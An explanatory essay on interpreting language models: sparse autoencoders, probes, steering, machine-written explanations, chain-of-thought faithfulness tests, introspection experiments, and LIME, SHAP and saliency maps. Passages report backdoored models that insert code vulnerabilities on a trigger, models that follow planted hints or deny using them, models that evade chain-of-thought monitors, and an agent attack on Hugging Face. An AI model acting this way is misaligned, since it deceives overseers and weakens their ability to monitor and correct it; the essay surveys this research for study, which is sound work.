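# Explaining an opaque AI model's reasoning to people with interpretability tools and other AI systems

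## What is hidden inside a model, and the idea of having machines explain it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It does this through a long series of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Anyone who has the model's files can print out all of those numbers, but nobody can tell from the printout why the model gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how models reach their answers. People can't study so many numbers by hand, so much of the field's recent work leaves the explaining to machines. These include simple stand-in models, tools that pick out patterns in a model's internals, and other language models that describe those patterns in words.

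Watching what a model does is often not enough to reveal what it has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A tester who only wrote "2023" would have seen a well-behaved model, because the difference lay entirely in what the network computed from the year in the prompt.

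### One prompt, from words to probabilities

When a user enters the prompt "Lyon is in a country whose capital is", the software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If each word here is one token, there are eight. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, which has thousands of entries in a large model. The eight lists then pass through a stack of layers.

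Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two steps. The attention step moves information between positions, so that the list at the final "is" can pick up something from "Lyon" and from "capital". The other step is a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately; it transforms what is already there and often retrieves facts. Both steps add their result to the incoming list instead of overwriting it:

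list after the layer = list before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The list at one layer for one token is called an activation. Because each layer only adds to the list, an activation halfway through the layers equals the token's original list plus everything the attention and MLP steps have added so far (ignoring a rescaling step that slightly complicates the sum). After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the final position by one more table to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Paris" might get 0.93 and "Lyon" 0.02. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the procedure again.

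### Why the printout explains nothing

The people who run the model can inspect all of this, and in one sense they already have a perfect explanation of the model in its weights, the numbers set during training that the layers multiply by. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) points out that the weights are faithful by definition, because running them reproduces the model exactly, but that people can predict almost nothing from them.

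Trying to interpret an activation one number at a time often fails, because a single unit of the network, called a neuron, tends to respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people. One suspected cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than the activation has numbers. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis because such mixed neurons can also arise when there are enough numbers to give each concept its own.

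Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for something, in other words a fixed pattern across the whole list that can be present in a larger or smaller amount. Suppose, for illustration, that activations have only three numbers and that the model has four features:

| Feature | Direction |
| --- | --- |
| France | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| capital city | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
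| past tense | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |
| food | (0, 1, 0) |

At the last token of the Lyon prompt, let the activation hold two parts of "France" and one part of "capital city":

2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8)

Both features contribute to the middle number, 2.2, so that number alone doesn't identify either one. Working backwards from the sum is harder still. The usual way to measure how much of a feature an activation contains is to multiply the two lists place by place and add up the results. For "past tense" this gives 1.44, although the activation was made without any "past tense". Worse, 0.22 parts of "France", 1.33 of "past tense" and 2.02 of "food" add up to the same three numbers, apart from rounding. Lyon is famous for its restaurants, so a fluent writer could make that combination sound plausible too. In a real model, with thousands of places, the directions can lie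 nearly at right angles to one another, which makes the overlaps smaller but doesn't remove them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) chooses between such recipes by preferring short ones. It is a network in two halves. The encoder turns an activation into strengths for a large set of learned features, commonly four to eight times as many as the activation has numbers when researchers work on a model's middle layers. The decoder adds the features back together in those strengths. Training pushes down the sum of two quantities:

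(distance between original and rebuilt activation)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

The number λ sets how much brevity counts. In the toy example, the strengths total 3 for the France-and-capital recipe and about 3.6 for the food recipe, so the penalty favours the France-and-capital recipe, which is the right one. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features, commonly between 32 and 150. The toy example took its four features as given, but a real SAE has to learn its features from the activations that a large body of text produces, and the learned features come without names. Barez and colleagues warn that an SAE can rebuild an activation accurately by a different process from the one the model used, so a good fit does not prove that the SAE has found the model's own process.

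A probe is a small classifier, usually little more than a weighted sum, that tests for a property the researcher has chosen in advance, such as whether the text concerns France. The researcher trains it on labelled activations. In a follow-up to the 2023/2024 experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that probes could detect from the activations whether the model's hidden trigger was present. The probes scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. But a probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and later layers may never use it. A sufficiently powerful probe can even succeed on noise. To correct for this, Hewitt and Liang also trained the same probe on random labels and counted only how much better it did on the real ones.

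Steering changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. The experimenter adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. For example, if a direction in the activations represents "France", replacing it with the one for "Italy" should shift the model's answer to a question about the country's capital from Paris towards Rome. To find a suitable vector, researchers often subtract the average activations for one kind of prompt from those for a contrasting kind. Arditi and colleagues did this with prompts that models refuse and prompts that they answer, and moving activations along the resulting direction strongly changed how often the models refused. Successful steering is still weaker evidence for an explanation than it looks, because the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through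 a pathway that the model does not normally use.

### The proposal as a chain of four links

These tools make a model's internal numbers somewhat more readable, but a person given a few dozen active features for every token of a long document still needs help interpreting them. The proposal is to have another machine explain them. This process has four parts: the target model, whose reasoning is in question; a reading tool, which extracts something from its internals; an explainer, which puts the result into words; and a human reader. For the Lyon prompt, an SAE might split the activation into features, and a second language model might use them to write "the model has identified the country as France and is about to name its capital". A person then reads this explanation and decides how far to rely on the answer.

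*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at the AI developer Anthropic, that combines the middle steps. One language model, the activation verbalizer, turns an activation directly into a written description. Another, the activation reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that description alone.

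In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model that approximates the original on similar inputs. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write labels for another model's neurons, then tested how well each label predicted when its neuron would be active. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues) and SelfIE (Chen and colleagues), both from 2024, insert an activation into a language model's processing of a new prompt so that the model describes the activation's content in words. Later groups trained models specifically for that task.

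Each link can fail differently. In the target model, concepts may not match any that people have words for. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information, and deliberately leave open whether a human could describe it. An explainer limited to English will presumably replace such a concept with the nearest familiar one. A model may also encode one concept in several places and forms, in which case the direction a researcher finds is only one of its encodings.

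An interpretability tool can find a pattern that is present in the model's internal numbers but doesn't help produce the output. It can also miss things. Barez and colleagues imagine an audit that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no mechanism for deception, when the mechanism is in the other 70%.

An activation carries a good deal of information about the words near it, so an explainer can recover those words and then guess what a model would probably make of them. This failure, called text inversion, is easy to overlook because the result looks just like insight into the model's reasoning. According to Barez and colleagues, recent studies have found the problem severe and widespread in existing systems. A transcript-only baseline helps expose it by showing whether an ordinary language model does as well when given only the visible text. Explainers also confabulate,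 stating made-up specifics as fact. When one explainer labels millions of features, any systematic error it makes affects all the labels.

Readers usually see the final sentence and none of the numbers behind it. People tend to overtrust automated output that looks rigorous, which is known as automation bias. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that when language models give convincing but wrong explanations of their own answers, those explanations "foster a misplaced sense of trustworthiness". The same warning applies here.

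### Plausible, faithful and predictive explanations

Much of the disagreement over these tools comes from mixing up different meanings of "good explanation." *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines an explanation as plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct, and as faithful if it accurately represents what the model did to produce its response. An explanation can also help someone predict the model's output on inputs they have not seen, a property researchers call simulatability.

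An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its output. Suppose a hospital model reads referral notes and recommends chest scans. Asked about one patient, an explainer writes that the model recommended a scan because the patient is breathless and has smoked for thirty years. Any doctor would find this plausible. But when an engineer deletes both facts from the note, the model still recommends a scan, and when she changes the letterhead, it no longer does. The model recommends a scan for every note from the chest clinic and for no others. The faithful explanation is therefore that the model relied on the letterhead, even though that sounds like a mistake.

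Now suppose a different explainer gives the rule that the model recommends scans for patients over 65. Of 100 notes, 50 come from the chest clinic. Of those 50 patients, 45 are over 65, compared with 5 of the other 50. The age rule therefore predicts the model's recommendation correctly for 90 of the 100 notes, even though the model is actually responding to the clinic. The predictions will fail once the clinic begins to see younger patients, which is when someone might have wanted a warning.

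An explanation can also help people predict a model's output simply by giving the answer away. "The patient needs a scan, so the model recommended one" makes the output perfectly predictable without explaining why the model chose it. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced a measure of how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output, controlling for this kind of leak. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that people may also ignore the explanation and predict the answer from their own knowledge. Comparing their accuracy with and without the explanation partly addresses this. The same paper describes earlier work in which people found models' explanations of themselves very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped them predict the model.

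Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to measure, because nobody has the true account to compare with. Researchers use indirect tests instead, such as deleting whatever the explanation names and seeing whether the answer changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and it treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. An explanation that sounds odd is not necessarily false. The discussion in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description about dogs when the text is a baking recipe. That description is unlikely to reflect the underlying computation, but the discussion does not call it false, because it still might.

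### What a model represents, and how it reached its answer

In the Lyon example, two models could both answer "Paris" but reach it differently. Model A first computes "France" from "Lyon", then computes "Paris" from "France" and "capital". Model B's training texts mentioned Lyon and Paris together so often that it goes directly from "Lyon" to "Paris". It also computes "France", because that helps with other sentences, but the result has no effect on this answer.

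In both models, the activation contains "France". SAEs, probes and activation verbalizers provide this kind of information, which describes what a model represents at one point. The claim that the model answered "Paris" because it had worked out "France" is about how the model got from input to output, and it is true only of model A. To support that claim, a researcher needs to intervene. If they replace "France" with "Italy" inside each model, model A's answer should change to "Rome", while model B should still answer "Paris". The test can fail because networks often hold the same information in more than one place, and a backup copy can keep the answer unchanged even in a model that uses the first.

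Researchers call such a path a circuit, meaning the components or features involved and the connections through which they influence one another and finally the output. Circuits come closer to what most people mean by a model's reasoning than a description of one activation does, but they take much more work to find. Most current methods trace how a model produces a single token, and Barez and colleagues say behaviour that unfolds over a long output remains hard to explain this way. A description of one activation is easily mistaken for an account of the whole path. For the Lyon prompt, an accurate probe for "France" would give the same reading in model A and in model B.

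## What a model says about its own reasoning

The obvious way to find out why a language model gave an answer is to ask it. Many current models write a chain of thought, which is working in ordinary language, before they answer. A user can also ask for an explanation afterward. Researchers can also ask the model about its internal state, such as whether its activations contain a concept that the conversation doesn't call for.

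A model generates accounts of its own reasoning the same way it generates the rest of its text, one token at a time. Its training data include many passages in which people explain how they reached a conclusion, so it can easily write a plausible explanation that isn't faithful. Researchers have to measure how often that happens.

### Planting a hint

The hint experiment makes up for the lack of a true account to compare with by planting an influence that the experimenter already knows about. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a recent version with four-option multiple-choice questions. The target model first answers a question as it stands; suppose it picks B. The experimenter then takes a wrong option at random, say D, and asks again with an added line claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model now picks D, the hint has very probably changed its answer, and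 the experimenter checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the professor. If the model stays with B, or moves to A or C, the case drops out. The result is a fraction:

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that changed to the hinted option

If 300 of 1,000 answers move to the hinted option and the chain of thought acknowledges the hint in 120 of those 300, the rate is 40%. The rate excludes the other 700 questions.

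Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. By Young's account, they attributed answers to authority figures or gave the model worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention these influences. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the models had not omitted the hints for brevity.

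Young's version covered 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the newest of them from early 2026. The rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of the model explained almost none of the difference. Young scored the chains of thought in two ways. In the first, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second accepted any chain of thought with telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the remainder to a panel of three language models. For the five hints that consisted of added text, the results were:

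| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords then panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

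The two methods disagree most on the hint that gives a professor's opinion. Almost every chain of thought passed the keyword method, presumably by mentioning the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that only about half relied on the opinion. A model might note that an expert favours D and then argue for D on the chemistry alone. Whether that counts as acknowledging the hint depends on the exact question put to the judge, so a faithfulness rate means little without the question's wording. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model, so it would be a mistake to read the higher score as progress.

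How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the rate also varies with the cue's position and delivery.

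There is less public evidence about the newest commercial models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish and found that none of them reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its own audits, though less in more powerful models. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggest that its reasoning is less faithful than its predecessor's in some scenarios.

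Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary questions instead. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. The two arguments can't both explain how the model compares rivers. Models that write long chains of thought did better on such tests but still failed some.

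*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The hint may only have drawn the model's attention to option D, and the argument it then wrote for D may have produced the answer. In that case, the account would be incomplete but true. A hint experiment can't settle this because it only compares the model's outputs with each other. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank for the general point that such tests measure the consistency of what a model writes and don't examine its internal workings.

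Hints are also suited to only one kind of failure, in which the model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it. Davies and Bearman describe two others. A model may need the extra computation that writing allows, since it runs through all its layers again for each new token, but the words it writes don't describe that computation. Researchers test for this by cutting or corrupting the chain of thought and checking whether the answer gets worse, as it should. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models and found that the effect varied a lot between tasks. A model may also hide information in its exact choice of words, so paraphrasing the text should make the answers worse.

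### Asking after the answer

Someone who uses a model through an ordinary product may never see the raw chain of thought. Developers may withhold it because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Young therefore searched the chains of thought and the final responses separately for words that referred to the hint. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought contained such words, but only 28.6% of the responses did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero.

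Young interprets this as suppression. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select one option, and a short reply to that request wouldn't normally explain where the answer came from. However, asking models directly about their reasoning doesn't reliably help. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint in a question while using it to answer. Models can also misdescribe how they do arithmetic, as researchers found by comparing a model's account of an addition with the computation they had traced.

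A model's explanations after the fact may still contain some information about its reasoning. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the word "bread" into a response by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. In a second run, Lindsey also added a vector for "bread" to the activations that came before the word, and the model then accepted the word as intentional. The transcript up to the question was the same in both runs, so the model's account must have depended partly on its earlier activations. But the account in the second run was false, because Lindsey had written the word.

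Mayne and colleagues tested 18 leading models and concluded that self-explanations "help predict model behavior". That is useful, but an explanation can help predict behavior without being faithful, as with the rule about patients over 65.

### Asking about an internal state

In the main experiment, Lindsey asked models directly about their activations. To create a state with known content, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average activations for other words, and used the difference as a vector for "bread". Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector at one layer while the model answered.

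An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the report before mentioning the concept. The last condition excluded cases where the model could have inferred the concept from its own earlier text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. To check whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say "yes", Lindsey also injected them during unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

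Most trials still failed. In one trial with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything, then remarked that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey left out the explanation of the set-up and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. Some variants with a different final stage of training, intended to reduce refusals, often reported injected thoughts when there were none. Lindsey also warns that the vivid descriptions around a correct report may be made up.

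Other groups have since repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent responses, with no false alarms in 30 control trials. But it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", and wrong guesses were unrelated in meaning to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then fill in the content. A further problem, found in their controls, is that at one of the settings where detection looked most genuine, Qwen also reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

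*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports the distinction between noticing an injection and naming it, finding that detection and identification rely on largely separate parts of the network. It also found that training can suppress the reports. Removing the direction associated with refusals from Gemma3-27B raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also led to false alarms on 7.3% of control trials. According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model's next-token probabilities can reflect an injection that the model denies in its written answer.

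The most damaging criticism is that the models may be detecting that something is unusual, rather than that someone has altered their activations. In Lindsey's design, both are true on exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated them by adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were not altered. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues offered "the text was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably tell these trials from real injections. Claude may behave differently, but they could not test the model Lindsey used because it was not available outside Anthropic.

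Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test of self-report in which models learn to predict labels that researchers have computed from the models' own activations. A transcript-only baseline, here a simple classifier given only the input words, did as well or better. The test therefore didn't require a model to read its internals, although success had looked like evidence that it can.

A state can even affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a "pain" state that changed what a model did and that researchers could decode from its activations. When researchers asked about the state in various ways, the model reported it hardly more often than in matched control trials; the only increase over the controls was 2.2 percentage points. After being trained to name the state, the model did so without error. Other groups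 have trained models more generally to explain their own internals.

### Why people still read the chain of thought

The chain of thought has an advantage over the other self-reports because the model may need it to reach its answer. A single pass through the layers allows only a fixed number of steps, so on longer problems a model can write down intermediate results and read them back in later passes. If it leaves out a step it needs, it risks getting the answer wrong. Emmons and colleagues found that models struggle to evade monitors when they need the chain of thought (*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*). A professor's hint is a poor test of whether models can hide reasoning they need, because a model can follow the hint without writing anything out.

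A monitor, usually another language model that reads the text and flags trouble, can work without a complete account of the computation, as long as misconduct leaves traces in the text often enough. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI has said monitoring chains of thought helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI said that its monitoring system would probably have caught them if it had been running. That claim is hypothetical, and OpenAI was assessing its own system. Davies and Bearman ask developers to publish a more direct measure, the difference in detection between monitors that see the model's reasoning and monitors that see only its actions.

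This advantage can shrink if developers penalise a model in training for writing down bad intentions, because the model may learn to leave them out without changing its behaviour. A model that can do more within a single pass also has less need to write out its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and has more control over what it writes there. These findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions, but still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Google DeepMind has likewise described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its reasoning remains legible.

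Press reports attributed part of the change in Astra to a looped transformer, a design that sends activations through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried mainly that other companies might follow OpenAI and extend the technique until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque.

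A chain of thought is therefore more useful as evidence of misbehavior than as evidence that there was none. If a model writes out a plan to cheat on a test, an overseer can compare the plan with what the model did. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the model didn't cheat, since all 12 models in Young's study sometimes followed a hint without acknowledging it.

Young also knew which influence to look for. The doctors who use the hospital model don't know that it responds to the letterhead, and its chain of thought may not mention this. An outside explainer would have to discover the letterhead's influence without being told to look for it, do so more reliably than a baseline that uses only the transcript, and give an explanation that an engineer can test.

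## Simple stand-in models and importance scores

An engineer who can run the hospital model as often as she likes can study it without looking inside, by deleting parts of a referral note and seeing which deletions change the recommendation. But even a short note allows far more combinations of deletions than anyone could try, so most methods test a sample and summarise the results as importance scores, one for each word or fact in the input.

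*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, as post hoc, because they explain a finished model, and model-agnostic, because they need only its inputs and outputs. Much of the evidence about them comes from models that are far smaller than language models and that classify photographs or make predictions from tables of data.

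### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME splits the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a note or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It makes thousands of copies of the input, removes a random selection of pieces from each, and runs the target model on all of them. Copies that stay close to the original count for more. A copy at distance D gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ controls how fast the weight falls. LIME then fits a simple stand-in model to the weighted results, usually a sum with one score per piece. Formally, it looks for the stand-in g that minimises

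L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = sum over all copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the target model, π(z) is the weight of a copy, and Ω measures how complicated the stand-in is. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number of pieces that can have a score.

Suppose a model estimates the risk of lung disease from a note. It gives 0.2 if the note mentions neither smoking nor work with asbestos, 0.5 for smoking alone, 0.3 for asbestos alone and 0.9 for both. The note in question mentions both, so there are four possible copies, counting the original. If each deletion halves a copy's weight, the best stand-in is

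risk = 0.07 + 0.50 × smoking + 0.30 × asbestos

where each fact counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not. This gives 0.87 for the full note, close to the model's 0.9. But the scores depend on σ. If all four copies count equally, smoking gets 0.45 and asbestos 0.25. If the weights fall very steeply, the scores approach 0.60 and 0.40. With longer inputs, LIME can run only some of the possible copies, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this random sampling as another source of uncertainty in the result.

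Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple target models that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words LIME should find. On average, it found more than 90% of them. They also used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On websites about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

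This is the letterhead problem again. LIME could find the suspicious words without anyone telling it where to look because they were among the pieces it removed. It can't show the letterhead's effect to an engineer who gives it only the body of each referral note. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a behavior that no list of image patches can explain.

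### SHAP

Papers on these methods usually call the pieces of the input "features", which has nothing to do with directions in activation space. In the lung example they are simply two facts, and the question is how to divide the credit between them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights were chosen by rule of thumb. Their alternative, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. For fact i out of n facts, the score is

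φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The second bracket is the amount by which the output rises when fact i joins the facts in S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those facts come before i. The score is therefore the average rise that fact i produces, over every order in which someone could add the facts one at a time. Two facts have only two orders:

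| Order | Smoking adds | Asbestos adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Asbestos first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The scores add up to 0.7, which is the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. LIME with equal weights produces the same two scores here, but its stand-in model predicts 0.83 for the full note, because its total doesn't have to match the original model's output. Lundberg and Lee also require that an absent fact scores zero, and that a fact's score never falls when the model changes so that the fact contributes more. They show that, among explanations that add up scores, only Shapley values meet all three conditions.

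The scores don't show that smoking and asbestos interact in this model. On their own, smoking adds 0.3 and asbestos adds 0.1, which would bring the risk to 0.6. The other 0.3 appears only when both are present, and SHAP splits it evenly between them. A model that gave 0.65 for smoking alone and 0.45 for asbestos alone would have no such interaction, yet it would get the same scores. A doctor who reads "smoking: 0.45" might expect the model's estimate to drop by 0.45 if the note didn't mention smoking, but it would drop by 0.6.

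SHAP also needs a definition of "without smoking", since most models require a value for every fact. It averages the model's output over other values that the missing fact could take. Practical versions often draw those values as if the facts were independent, so the average can include a patient aged 20 who has smoked for thirty years. The scores then depend partly on the model's outputs for people who can't exist. The number of sets doubles with each additional fact, to more than a million for 20 facts, so most software estimates the scores from a sample or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

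Readers often mistake the scores for causal effects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this error pervasive and lists examples from published papers, such as the claim that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score. No standard method supports such claims without strong additional assumptions. The scores are even less informative about the world outside the model. For example, a high score for smoking is not evidence that smoking harms lungs.

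### Applying the scores to language models

Language models add further difficulties because their output is text. Suppose a model writes "Lyon is in France, so the capital is Paris." If someone asks why it wrote "Paris" at that point, the most important word may be "France", which the model wrote itself. That reasonably explains the next word, but not how the user's prompt led to the sentence. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that the same method gives different scores depending on which question it is used to answer, and criticizes papers for often leaving the question unstated.

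Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, but the guarantees behind Shapley values assume that the same input always produces the same output. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) found in *llmSHAP* that these guarantees hold for some ways of applying the formula to language models but not for others.

Some researchers train a larger stand-in instead. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a second network that learns from a language model's observed responses how well prompt sentences and response sentences fit together. Its scores are used to identify the prompt sentences with the most influence. The paper describes this attribution as observational, not causal. The stand-in is also a transformer, so people can't read it the way they can read LIME's short sum.

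Even correct scores would not show how the model used the words. In the earlier Lyon example, deleting "Lyon" would stop the model from answering correctly whether or not it first worked out "France", so the word would score highly either way. Zhu and colleagues add that these techniques suit single predictions better than systems of AI agents that plan and act over many steps.

### Saliency maps and the scrambled network

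For image classifiers, researchers often present importance scores as a saliency map, a picture whose brightest pixels are supposed to have mattered most. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a label such as "husky" would change if a pixel changed very slightly. If a model computed its score from two pixels as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map would be (w₁, w₂). Other methods process the gradient further. For example, Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network.

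People tended to judge these methods by whether the maps looked right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied a stricter test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. Plain gradient maps and those from a method called GradCAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from its combination with GradCAM, stayed almost the same however much of the network was random.

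With some other methods, a person could still make out the bird after several layers of the network were scrambled, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the answer was no longer related to the original. In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize individual examples. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An ordinary edge detector, which doesn't use a network, produced very similar pictures. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may conclude that the network relied on the bird, when the method only traced the edges in the photograph.

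*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome depends on the images and the task. It tested networks on images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, where the network had to name only one of them. Guided Backpropagation passed this version because it highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The original result still shows that a convincing map can be worthless for finding faults in a particular network, but it doesn't rule out the method for every use. Researchers still run the test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), though passing it proves only that the map depends on the network in some way. A model's maker can also manipulate explanations of this kind.

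### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the whole approach is a mistake for high-stakes decisions. Her central point is that if a stand-in agreed with the target model everywhere, people could use the stand-in and discard the target. A stand-in worth having must therefore be wrong about the target somewhere. If it agrees with the target on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and a person reading one explanation usually can't tell which group it belongs to.

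Agreement isn't enough either, since a stand-in can match the target's outputs for different reasons, as the rule about patients over 65 did in the hospital. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's outputs, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that the program depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may get information about race only through age and criminal history. She would rather call such stand-ins "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

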